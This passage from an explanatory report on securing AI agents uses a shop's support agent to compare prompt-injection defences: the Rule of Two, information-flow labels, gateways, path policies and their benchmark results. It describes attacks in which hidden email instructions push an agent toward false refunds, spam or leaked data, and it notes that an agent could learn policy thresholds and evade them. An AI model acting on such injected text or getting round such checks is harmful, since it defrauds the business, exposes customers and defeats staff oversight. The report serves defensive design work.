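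Willison's three conditions are a good test for data theft but a poor one for other harm. An attacker can trick the support agent into paying a false refund without any private data or outbound message. The test also treats each condition as either present or absent. An agent that can read one customer's order and write only to that customer meets all three, yet the attacker gains very little. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three together, which would rule out most customer support agents.

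### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Willison's idea and covers harmful actions as well as theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. A new session begins when the agent restarts with none of the earlier text in the model's context.

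The support agent has to read strangers' emails and order records, so the shop would have to restrict C, which covers external communication. Meta accepts an email agent if it writes only to trusted recipients or if a person checks its drafts first. The address on the order isn't trustworthy in the usual sense, because the customer may be the attacker. But if the data grant lets the agent read only that customer's orders, a reply to that address can reveal only what the customer is already allowed to see.

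Refunds are harder to fit into the rule because they have effects even when the agent messages nobody. Under a strict reading, a person would have to approve every refund. The shop has instead accepted that it could lose up to €500 a day. That seems reasonable for a kettle shop, but the same reasoning would not work for an agent that can delete records.

An agent can also change its properties during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that first does research on the internet without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The agent must not regain internet access afterwards, because hostile text from the first stage could cause it to send out what it read in the second.

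In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), Willison objected to one of the pairs that Meta's original diagram marked as safe, because an agent with untrusted inputs and the power to change things can do damage without seeing any private data. For example, an agent that manages the shop's public product reviews could delete them all if one contained an instruction to do so. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

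Meta says that following the rule isn't enough, because it doesn't address ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges, and a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning. Meta also concedes that some popular uses are hard to fit within the rule, such as background work where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective. The rule is therefore most useful early on, when a team can still split one agent into two or remove a tool, and less useful for an agent that needs all three properties.

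### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control restricts such agents' outputs more precisely by labeling data and checking the labels before each action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to computer security research from 1976 and stresses that untrusted text can make an agent do something unsafe even if none of that text appears in the output.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The first is the set of people who may read it. The second records whether it comes from a trusted source. When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the two sets of readers, the result has the readers

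*S* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂.

The result counts as trusted only if both sources do. Before an agent sends something to a set of recipients *R*, the strict version of the rule asks two questions:

- Is everyone in *R* also in *S*?
- Did the decision to send it, including the choice of recipients, depend only on trusted data?

The software allows the message only if both answers are yes.

The reply to Marie about the kettle passes the egress check. It draws on her order, which only she and staff may read, and the returns policy, which anyone may read. Only Marie and staff may therefore read the reply, and it goes only to Marie. Her untrusted email didn't determine the recipient, because the shop's standing instructions say to answer every complaint at the address on the order. The email does affect the reply's wording, but Costa and colleagues allow a rule that requires the action and recipient to be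 trusted without requiring the same of the message.

Now suppose the shop has swapped Marie's parcel with Paul's. A support worker lets the agent read both orders, and the agent writes to Marie to explain. The readers of the new message are

{Marie, staff} ∩ {Paul, staff} = {staff}.

Marie isn't in this set, so the mail system holds the message. This prevents the agent from accidentally telling Marie where Paul lives. It also blocks a harmless reply that doesn't mention Paul, because the software tracks which records the model read but not which of them affected its words. A support worker would have to read the draft and release it.

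In a similar example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. One, from Priya, contains early sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. After the agent has read both, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could reply to him.

Egress rules also check who chose the recipients, which matters even when the content is public. Suppose a customer's email contains hidden instructions for the agent to send the returns policy to a thousand strangers. Anyone may read the policy, but the software blocks the message because the list of recipients came from an untrusted email.

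Some designs use a looser rule. Microsoft's sample rule for Teams allows a message if either answer is yes, and otherwise refers it to a person.

| | All recipients may read the content | Some recipients may not |
|---|---|---|
| Only trusted data shaped the decision | Both versions allow it | Strict version refuses; looser version allows it |
| Untrusted data shaped the decision | Strict version refuses; looser version allows it | Strict version refuses; looser version asks a person |

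The looser version relies on the assumption that the user meant to share the information if no untrusted text was involved. This is fair when someone has just told an office assistant to send a particular file to a colleague. It is weaker for an agent that works unattended, because models also misread instructions when all the data is trusted, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. The shop should probably use the strict version for anything containing customers' details.

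### Using untrusted text without letting it decide

Applied naively, the strict rule would make the support agent useless, because the software would block every reply. The agent has to read a customer's email to answer it, and everything the model writes after that depends on untrusted text.

CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by dividing the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program that sets out every step in advance. The second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Other software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the security rules before each tool call.

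For a complaint, the program might find the sender's order, ask the second model whether the email reports a broken item, and refund the item if it does. It would then ask the second model to write a reply, which the program would send to the address on the order. Instructions hidden in the email could make the second model write a rude reply or wrongly answer "yes", but they couldn't add a step that looks up 500 other orders, because the first model wrote the program before either model had read the email.

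This works less well when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the main model choose its steps as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it under a name, such as "email 1", and shows the model only the name. The model can pass "email 1" to another tool without reading it. If the next step depends on the email's contents, the main model can have a second model answer a question about them in a restricted form, such as yes or no.

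Costa and colleagues suggest that a rule could let a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text influence an important action, because an attacker can do little with a single yes or no. For a refund, however, one false "yes" is enough for a fraudster to get money. Restricting the answer to yes or no prevents the email from changing the amount or the recipient, but the shop still needs its €50 ceiling and daily budget to limit losses from false claims.

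### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the set of tasks and planted attacks that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspecting each one. The discounted successes across all the agents included messages that the rules permitted and attacks that only changed the wording of a text, so "none" means that no attack violated the rules Costa and colleagues had chosen.

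The drop in completed tasks varied greatly. The table shows results without attacks, along with the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

| Type of task | Steps depend on what the agent reads | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
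| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES usually recovered some of the tasks lost to the checks, but it still lost nearly half of the banking and messaging tasks. Some of these losses are intentional, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. Software can't use labels to tell a genuine bill from a forged one if both arrived the same way.

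FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on the travel tasks because GPT-4o had trouble working with text that it couldn't see. The checks didn't reduce the number of travel tasks the ordinary agent completed, since many of them use tools that the rules permit even after the agent has read untrusted text. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Newer models may fail fewer tasks through confusion, but they will still fail those that the rules forbid.

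Costa and colleagues knew where the attacks would appear when they wrote the labels, and they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A shop doesn't know where future attacks will appear, so it would have to either mark more fields as untrusted, and have its agent complete fewer tasks, or risk missing a field that an attack uses.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives stronger evidence on security from a test of ELBA, a system in which the agent writes small programs and software checks each one before it runs. The check rejects any program that could affect the outside world in a way the developer hasn't permitted. Labels follow the data while a program runs. When a model reads untrusted data, the model's privileges drop to those of the data's source, much as David C recommends. Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets the agent read something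 and then decide what to do next.

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks, using Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.4. With the rules on, CaMeL completed four to six tasks and ELBA eight to ten. With the rules off, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 and ELBA 14 to 18. The task set is small, but ELBA also did better in larger sets of runs with attacks present, completing 40 to 52 of 105 tasks with the rules on, compared with 22 to 30 for CaMeL.

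Both systems resisted every attack in this comparison even with the rules switched off, so the attacks were too weak to show whether the rules helped. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by altering ELBA to make any sub-agent that read a planted instruction carry it out.

| ELBA, planted instructions always followed | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules off | 16% to 42% | 67% to 76% |
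| Rules on | 0% | 40% to 48% |

The ranges cover the four models, with 735 runs for each model and setting. In 29 of the runs with the rules on, AgentDojo recorded a success because the agent had opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues checked these runs by hand and found that the agent had leaked no data and broken no rule.

The sub-agents always obeyed the attacker, so the result did not depend on a model recognising an attack. This makes it more convincing than a low attack success rate against a well-behaved model. It shows that software can enforce these rules on these tasks, but not that the rules cover everything a business would want to prevent. With the rules in place, each model's task completion rate fell by between 23 and 33 percentage points. ELBA also took about three times as long to run as CaMeL.

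Zhou and colleagues note that a strict rule can act as a first filter, which lets permitted actions go ahead and sends refused ones to a person. An organisation therefore doesn't have to abandon every task that the rules refuse. If the shop's rules wrongly held half of its harmless replies, staff would still read only half as many as they would if they checked them all.

### Labels across several agents

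If the support agent pastes an order into a message to a sub-agent and the label isn't passed along with the text, the sub-agent's software can't tell who may read the text or whether to trust it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that protecting each agent separately with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole group. Each agent treats text its tools return as untrusted, but treats a message from the agent above it as instructions. Untrusted text that one agent passes on can therefore be treated as instructions by the next. They propose sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, with labels attached to the data.

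Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the designs by extending AgentDojo to groups of agents, with five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no protection, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0% with the new design. The small gap between the last two figures partly reflects which attacks the test contained, because the team also built an attack that succeeded against separately protected agents. Agents completed fewer tasks with the new design, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

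The comparison tested whether attacks could change what the agents did. Peters-Gill and colleagues left out rules about who may read what because the results would have depended on which rules they chose. The comparison therefore gives no estimate of what the shop would lose by enforcing reader sets across all its agents.

### Labels in working software

Developers can already try some of this. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in the company's toolkit for building agents. A developer labels each source of data and states which labels each tool will accept. The software combines the labels and checks them before each tool call. GitHub has also added labels to its connector and experimental checks to its command-line coding agent.

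Microsoft's toolkit treats a tool's output as trusted and public by default, so if a developer forgets to label a tool, protection is lost without anyone noticing. Vault, by contrast, refuses the request if an administrator forgets to set an agent's ceiling. Microsoft is considering a stricter default and has asked developers for their views. Until the default changes, the shop would have to check every tool's label before the support agent goes live.

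Choosing the right label also takes judgement. Microsoft labels everything in a private GitHub project as trusted. That is sensible if only employees write there, but staff may copy a customer's complaint into a private project to discuss it. The customer's words, including any hidden instructions, would then be labelled as trusted.

The opposite problem is that labels tend to become stricter over time. In Microsoft's toolkit, one untrusted item marks the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. An agent that handles 400 emails in one run would soon have read so many customers' details that it could not send anything it wrote to anyone outside the shop. The shop can avoid this by starting a new run for each complaint, which also stops one customer's hidden instructions from affecting another customer's reply.

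### What egress rules cannot rule out

Egress rules control only the first transfer out of the organisation, and a permitted recipient can pass the information on. Marie may forward the reply she receives, and if she uses a work address, her employer may be able to read it. The shop's helpdesk supplier receives every ticket and may share it with its own suppliers. To limit this further sharing, the shop has to rely on contracts, the law and sending no more than the recipient needs.

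Content filters can also miss sensitive information when its form changes. A filter that looks for 16-digit card numbers won't recognise the same number written out in words, and one that looks for names may miss a description of the person. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because that would be a failing grade in web security. Labels are more robust against rewording, because a message's label depends on what the agent read, not on how it phrases the message.

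Even labels can't prevent every leak. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson called this difficulty the "confinement problem". He observed that a program can reveal information through effects that nobody intended as messages, such as how heavily it loads a shared computer.

Costa and colleagues guarantee only that FIDES blocks direct flows, in which secret data ends up in something an outsider can read. Someone who sees which actions an agent takes, and in what order, may still work out a little of what it knows. For example, if a shop's support agent pays most refunds at once but always sends one customer's to a person, that customer may guess that the shop has flagged her account for fraud, although no message mentions it. The guarantee also doesn't cover the timing or size of messages.

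Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would cover such hints, but rejected it because it would essentially stop an agent from doing anything outsiders could see once it had read something secret. An organisation therefore has to decide how much small leaks matter to it. The shop can tolerate a customer's guess about a fraud flag, but a company that lets an agent read merger plans may prefer to give the agent no means of outside communication.

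### Agents that browse or write to strangers

An allowlist suits the support agent because the shop knows in advance which services and customers it deals with. Writing one is harder for an agent that searches the web, and harder still for an agent with a whole browser, because IMDA notes that such an agent can do anything a person could do with a computer and a browser, without needing a specific tool for each action.

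Many agents need less web access than they first appear to. If the support agent only has to track parcels, the shop can limit it to the courier's tracking site. Meta describes a travel assistant that may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it has composed itself. Zhou and colleagues mention a similar restriction in Google's Chrome browser, which limits the sites an agent can read or change. These measures keep an agent useful without opening the whole internet to it, though its searches may miss a page that has the answer.

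When an agent needs the open web, the shop can instead remove its access to private data. Meta's example is a research assistant that runs in an isolated browser with none of the user's accounts logged in. The shop could use a similar, separate agent to compare kettle prices on competitors' websites. This agent would have no access to orders, customer records or the support inbox, so a hostile page could give it false prices but could not obtain a customer's address.

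The shop has to make a similar choice about emails to strangers. If someone who has never bought anything asks whether a kettle works in Canada, the rule that permits replies only to the address on the order would block the answer. The shop could let the agent reply to any sender in a run where it can read only the catalogue and the returns policy, which are both public. It could also cap the number of new addresses the agent may email in a day, to limit the damage if someone used the agent to send spam.

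The hardest case is an agent that must write to strangers and needs secret information to do its job. Suppose the shop wants an agent to negotiate with new suppliers and has privately decided to pay no more than €18 per kettle. Label rules would block any message the agent wrote after reading that limit, because the supplier isn't allowed to read it. The shop could instead withhold the limit from the agent and have separate software reject any deal above €18. The agent couldn't be tricked into stating the figure, but a patient supplier could still estimate it from the offers the shop turns down.

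## Where are the controls enforced, and how do they depend on one another?

In the shop, the refund service enforces the budget, the order database enforces the data grant and the mail system enforces the egress rule. That works for one agent with four tools. A company with dozens of agents would have to build the same checks into every service, so many designs put them in a gateway, a program through which agents reach models, tools and networks.

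### How a gateway handles a request

For each request, the gateway identifies the agent, looks up its limits, allows or refuses the request, and logs the decision. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes these steps for an agent that calls an outside tool:

1. The gateway intercepts the call, which carries the agent's cryptographic identity.
2. It checks whether an access rule lets this agent reach this destination.
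3. It looks up the destination in the registry, which lists approved tools as well as agents. An unlisted destination needs a rule that names its web address.
4. Optional filters inspect the content for sensitive data or signs of prompt injection.
5. The gateway forwards the call.

If no rule permits the call, the gateway refuses it. These steps don't include a volume budget, so a company would have to enforce one in the tool itself or in other software that the gateway queries.

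According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the gateways companies already use for ordinary web services mainly check a user's token and count requests, while an agent gateway checks the agent's identity and current task at every call. It also tracks spending and limits how long a chain of agents calling other agents can grow. Each task gets a reference number that stays with it through every agent and tool, so an engineer could connect a refund to the email that prompted it.

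A rule can be as short as one example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which lets a user called John process refunds of less than $500. The software refuses anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. Each decision depends only on the current request, including who is asking, which tool they want and the amount. A rule can therefore enforce the shop's €50 ceiling, but other software has to keep the running total for the €500 daily budget.

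### A design for Kubernetes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) describes a complete set of controls for agents that maintain containerized programs on Kubernetes. These agents read alerts and logs, restart failing programs and change how many copies of a program run. The design assumes that after a successful prompt injection, the attacker controls everything the agent does.

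The agents can connect only to the gateway, the model provider and the service that looks up network addresses, so they cannot directly reach the interface that controls Kubernetes. Separate tool servers hold the credentials and make the changes. The gateway checks the details of each call as well as the tool's name, because changing the number of copies of a program is routine but setting it to zero shuts the program down. The gateway also stores a fingerprint of each tool's approved description and isolates the tool's server if the description changes, since the model reads that text and an attacker could hide instructions in it.

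How much an agent may do alone depends on the type of action and where it takes place:

| Type of action | Development | Staging (a final test copy) | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: read logs or settings | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose: draft a change for review | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the draft |
| Act: make the change | Automatic | Automatic, and the agent's operators are notified | A person approves first |
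| Destroy: delete something | A person approves first | A person approves first | Refused |

These tiers would require a person to approve every refund, as would a strict reading of Meta's Rule of Two. The shop relies on its caps instead.

The design also includes circuit breakers, which stop an agent whose actions aren't working and hand the problem to a person. They do this after repeated failed repairs of the same program, after repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the reading that set off the alert. Without a circuit breaker, an agent could keep restarting a program whose real problem is a broken database, because each restart is permitted and a large budget would allow many of them.

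Podala Narasimha did not test the design, so the paper reports no attack success rates, delays or costs. Its table of which layer counters which threat rests on the author's judgement. The paper proposes experiments that would add the layers one at a time, measure the delay and count how many approvals each incident requires. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a similar Kubernetes design in which only the tool gateway can connect to outside systems. The two designs show that specialists favour this arrangement, but not how well it works.

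### One refund and the records behind it

Suppose the shop installs a gateway, and the support agent has already refunded €410 today when Marie writes about her €32 kettle.

| Request | Control | Records consulted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | Agent registry | The entry for support-agent-01 | The agent is active, and its entry lists the tool |
| Look up the order | Data grant | The grant, the sender's address in the mail system and the list of open complaints | The database returns Marie's order and no others |
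| Refund €32 | Volume budget | The €50 ceiling and today's running total | The total becomes €442, so the refund can go ahead |
| Send the money and the reply | Egress rule | The payment card and email address on the order | The money goes back to Marie's card and the reply goes to her address |

The gateway needs the current registry entry for every request and the current running total for every refund.

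The egress rule relies on the order record being correct. If the agent could edit orders, hidden instructions could make it replace Marie's address with an attacker's and then send a reply there. The egress check would pass because the address would match the one on the order. The rule is safe only because the data grant lets the agent read orders but not change them. The grant and the budget both rely on the registry to identify the agent making each request.

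### Removing one control at a time

Without the registry, the outcome depends on how the gateway treats unknown agents. If it refuses them, they can do nothing. If it lets them through, they have no budget or data grant to limit them. Limits that cover every caller still apply, such as the refund service's €50 ceiling and the firewall's allowlist. Per-agent limits are much weaker, because five copies of the support agent under five names could refund €2,500 a day.

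Without the volume budget, every refund would still be at most €50 and go to the card that paid for the order, but none of the other checks would stop the €20,000 in refunds after the courier strike. The registry would still help staff find the person who can switch the agent off.

If the data grant did not limit which orders the agent could read, hidden instructions could make it fetch every order in one lookup, and a cap on the number of lookups would not prevent this. The egress rule would block an upload to an outside website, but not a reply to an attacker who is also a customer, unless a content check caught other customers' details in the reply.

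Without the egress rule, the agent could write to anyone. If the shop starts a new run for each complaint, though, the agent would have only one customer's order to reveal. If Marie forwarded a message containing hidden instructions, the agent could send her address to a stranger. A cap on recipients would limit how much spam it could send.

For this agent, a tight data grant therefore protects customers' details better than a tight egress rule. If an agent's job requires it to read merger plans, a tight egress rule protects those plans better, because the data grant has to include them.

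### Two permitted steps that break a rule

A gateway that checks each request separately can miss a violation made up of several permitted steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a bank with an information barrier between staff who advise on company deals and staff who trade shares. An advisory agent is allowed to read about a pending deal and to ask a trading agent for help with a task. If it does both, information from the two sides of the barrier ends up in one place, although both agents acted within their permissions.

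Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of everything relevant that has happened so far:

*π*ⱼ(*A*, *P*ᵢ, *s*\*, *Σ*) → [0, 1].

Here *A* is the agent and its registered details, *P*ᵢ is the path (the steps it has taken in this task), *s*\* is the step it proposes next, and *Σ* is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The result is the probability that the proposed step would violate policy *j*. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision.

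For the bank, *Σ* would record that the advisory agent has read data from the advisory side. The policy returns 1 if the agent's next step involves the trading side and 0 if it doesn't. Ordinary access control is a special case that depends only on the agent and the type of action. The shop's daily budget already depends on earlier steps, and information-flow labels attach similar history to the data. The software usually needs only a few facts from the history, such as the most sensitive data read so far and whether a person has given approval.

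When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into one score:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…(1 − *π*ₙ).

If two policies return 0.2 and 0.3, the combined score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. The organisation chooses the scores at which the software blocks the step or pauses for a person.

Many low scores can combine into a high one. If twenty policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 0.64, which could block a step that is low-risk under every individual policy, as Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also gives a true probability only if the possible violations are independent, and violations of two policies about customer data usually aren't. More fundamentally, nobody yet has enough labelled records to show that a result of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation. Most practical policies avoid these problems by returning only 0 or 1.

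The paper reports no experiments. It describes software from Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. The software's shared record can lag slightly behind events, so it may miss a violation when many agents act at once. Kaptein and colleagues leave open how much of a sub-agent's history should pass back to its parent. Their framework also does not address an agent that learns the thresholds and reaches a forbidden result through steps that each score low.

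### Tests of rules about sequences

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) tests simpler rules of this kind on 280 customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and hotels, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model. It gives the example of a rule that requires an approval before any refund and caps the refund at $42.

| How the procedure was applied | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
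|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 32% |
| As instructions in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| By a second model that judged each call | 24% | 98% |
| By software that tracked the sequence | 90% | 98% |

The software did so well partly because Xiao and colleagues could convert the benchmark's precisely written procedures directly into rules. A shop would have to start from a staff handbook with gaps and vague wording.

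General rules fared much worse in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), which applied five of them to recorded AgentDojo runs. One rule required approval before any payment. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the software flagged every payment for breaking the approval rule.

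Kekatos and colleagues also tried rules that check where a payee or recipient came from. An attacker who planted one line in text the agent read could defeat a simple version in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The weakness disappeared when the software accepted only values from the proper lookup. For the same reason, the shop's refund service should take the payment card from the order database and never from an email.

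A rule can also be specific to one task. In *Sapien*, a system from Google (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the rule from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. If someone asks her assistant to refund whoever sent her money last week, the agent must first list her transactions and can then pay only a sender and an amount that appear there. Tiffany and colleagues analysed whether each rule would permit an attack if the attacker fully controlled the agent. The rules excluded 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks. On Toolathlon, they excluded about twice as many attacks as a list of permitted tools did. The agents completed nearly as many tasks with the rules as without them.

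The shop couldn't use this method directly, because its agent's requests come from strangers. Its staff would have to write the sequence for a refund themselves, but only once for each kind of complaint.

### Traffic that avoids the gateway

In practice, some tool calls will bypass the check that Tiffany and colleagues assume every call passes through. Google Cloud supports its agent gateway on two of its own platforms, so the gateway would not cover the laptop agent or the helpdesk supplier's feature. The gateway handles all web traffic, but it can read details such as a tool's name only in calls that use the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to tools. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent that can write and run code may also open its own connections.

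The best way to keep agents from bypassing the gateway is to remove the other routes. In Podala Narasimha's design, network rules block direct connections, and an agent that got around them would still lack the tool servers' credentials. Services should also keep their own checks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds the gateway to those checks rather than replacing them, so the order database would still check a request that bypassed the gateway.

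Podala Narasimha's sample network rules still let agents contact the model provider directly, and sending those calls through the gateway is optional. If a company doesn't send them through it, the gateway can't count the tokens the agents use, and the company has to enforce its token budget with the provider.

### Wrong settings and stale rules

A single setting can disable a gateway for every agent at once. The August 2026 edition of Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes an audit-only mode, in which the access check records the requests it would have refused but lets them through. Google recommends starting with this mode, which is useful for testing new rules. But if someone forgets to switch it off, the log will fill with refusals for requests that the gateway actually let through.

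Podala Narasimha proposes a second check, in which Kubernetes itself should reject an agent's attempt to set a program's copies to zero if the gateway fails to stop it. The paper's sample rule applies only to accounts in the group called "agents", but in the full design the tool servers make the changes, and their accounts are in a different group. The paper says elsewhere that the rules should cover both, but if a team copied the sample unchanged, the second check would never examine the tool servers' requests.

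Two checks can also fail because of the same mistake. If the shop generates the settings of both the gateway and the refund service from its registry, a typo that turns €500 into €5,000 will affect both. The shop should set at least one limit separately, such as a daily cap with the payment provider. It could also attempt a forbidden €60 refund on a test account every morning and alert an engineer if the payment succeeds.

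Rules also become outdated. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) uses the term "policy drift" for when a company's written policy doesn't reach the software that should apply it, and describes a support agent that follows a policy the company has already replaced. Suppose the shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 but nobody updates the refund service. A refund on day 45 would pass all four controls. Kaptein and colleagues recommend giving each set of rules a version number, recording which version produced each decision, and testing new rules on a sample of past runs before enforcing them. The tests catch rules that block too much, but someone still has to notice that the written policy has changed.

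### Delay and breakdowns

Fixed checks add little delay. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds for a decision made on the same system, compared with 53 milliseconds reported for a rival design that consults a registry in the cloud. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of about 0.2 milliseconds, and *Cartograph* (2026) found that sending a call through its gateway added 5 milliseconds, or 0.8%. The developers took these measurements themselves in small tests, and a busy gateway could be slower. Even so, four checks of 53 milliseconds would delay the emailed reply to Marie's complaint by only about a fifth of a second, which she would not notice. Checking with a second model takes longer. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, it added a median of 1.34 seconds per task, compared with 0.135 seconds for the software that tracked the sequence.

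A breakdown is more serious, because every agent depends on the gateway. The organisation has to decide in advance whether agents stop when the gateway fails or continue without checks. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping the only acceptable default where regulation requires the controls to work. *Bounded Agents* describes a stricter design, in which an action is refused if the gateway can't record it. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. The shop can let emails wait or have staff answer them, but an agent that handles urgent requests needs people ready to take over.

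A second gateway reduces the risk of an outage, but the two must share one running total, or each would allow the support agent €500 a day. It doesn't protect against an attacker who takes control of the gateway software and approves his own requests. The shop would then have to rely on limits that the gateway can't change, such as the daily cap at the payment provider.

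## Which management practices do the controls support?

The four controls create records and let staff restrict or stop an agent, but people still have to read the records and decide when to act. The table covers an agent's life from approval to retirement.

| Practice | What the controls supply | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | A draft registry entry listing tools, data and limits | Decide whether the job suits an agent at all |
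| Named owner | The names of the owner and a deputy | Be reachable, and understand the agent well enough to make decisions about it |
| Staged release | Budgets, data grants and egress rules that staff can widen one at a time | Judge whether the results justify the next step |
| Change review | Version numbers and a history of each limit | Notice when a small edit changes what the agent decides |
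| Access review | Expiry dates, and logs of what the agent read | Remove access that nobody can justify |
| Incident response | A way to suspend the agent, a list of its keys, and logs of lookups and messages | Decide to stop it, and tell the people affected |
| Audit | Allowed and refused requests, and running totals | Choose samples and follow up anything odd |
| Retirement | The keys to revoke | Take over the agent's work |

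### Approval and ownership

Dayos, a company that sells automation software, scored every type of request to its own IT helpdesk before letting an agent handle any of them. It asked how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. According to the case study that IMDA published, the agent now resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, with only the user's confirmation. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

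The scores depend on people's judgement, which can be wrong. Dayos puts access requests in the automated group because it considers them fully reversible. Staff can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but they can't take back what someone has read in the meantime. For the same reason, the shop should treat an email to the wrong customer as irreversible, even though it can absorb a mistaken €50 refund.

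IMDA would let an organisation tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The shop should also name a person, because a supervising agent can pass on an alert but can't be held accountable for a refund, and a department may have nobody on duty at night. That person may need technical help. At PwC Singapore, for example, the owner of a report-drafting agent confirms that its use is appropriate and properly supervised, while a separate technical team maintains the agent and watches for changes in the model.

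### Widening the limits in stages

GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, began releasing AI coding assistants to its staff in October 2025. In the first phase, IMDA reports, only GovTech employees could use them, and only on less critical systems with less access to data. The assistants could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. During this phase, GovTech set up central logging and a way to reach approved tools from an isolated environment, and had testers attack the safeguards. It was then starting to extend access to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow, and to add outside tools gradually, beginning with the design program Figma. The case study gives no count of errors or incidents, so it doesn't show how much harm this approach prevented.

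The shop could start with refunds of up to €10 and a budget of €50 a day. If staff check 300 refunds and find no mistakes, the true error rate for similar complaints is probably below 1%. (When *n* trials produce no failures, the upper end of the 95% range is roughly 3/*n*.) But at five refunds a day, that would take 60 days. The shop would learn faster if the agent proposed every refund and staff paid it. Neither trial would show how the agent behaves during a courier strike unless one occurred, so the shop still needs the daily budget afterwards.

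The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to reduce an agent's access as well as when to expand it. The shop should write down in advance what would trigger a reduction, because a busy team may be reluctant to take work back from an agent.

### Changes and access reviews

IMDA advises organisations to define what triggers a change review, such as a new model or tool, a change in the business, worse performance or new regulation. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as "prompt refinements", and a full review for a new model or more autonomy.

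The support agent example shows a weakness in this division, because the added sentence about late parcels would count as a prompt refinement even though it could cause refunds. The shop should classify changes by their effect. It could run 200 old complaints through both versions of the agent with payments switched off, and the owner could review every case where the decisions differ.

In an access review, the owner compares what the agent is allowed to read with what it has read. If the agent can open five years of orders but has opened none older than six months, she has a good reason to narrow the grant. The agent may still need the access, because a product recall might require older orders. She may also renew every grant without checking how it was used. If each grant expires unless she renews it, a forgotten review at least leads to a blocked lookup that someone will report, rather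 than permanent access.

### An incident at 02:00

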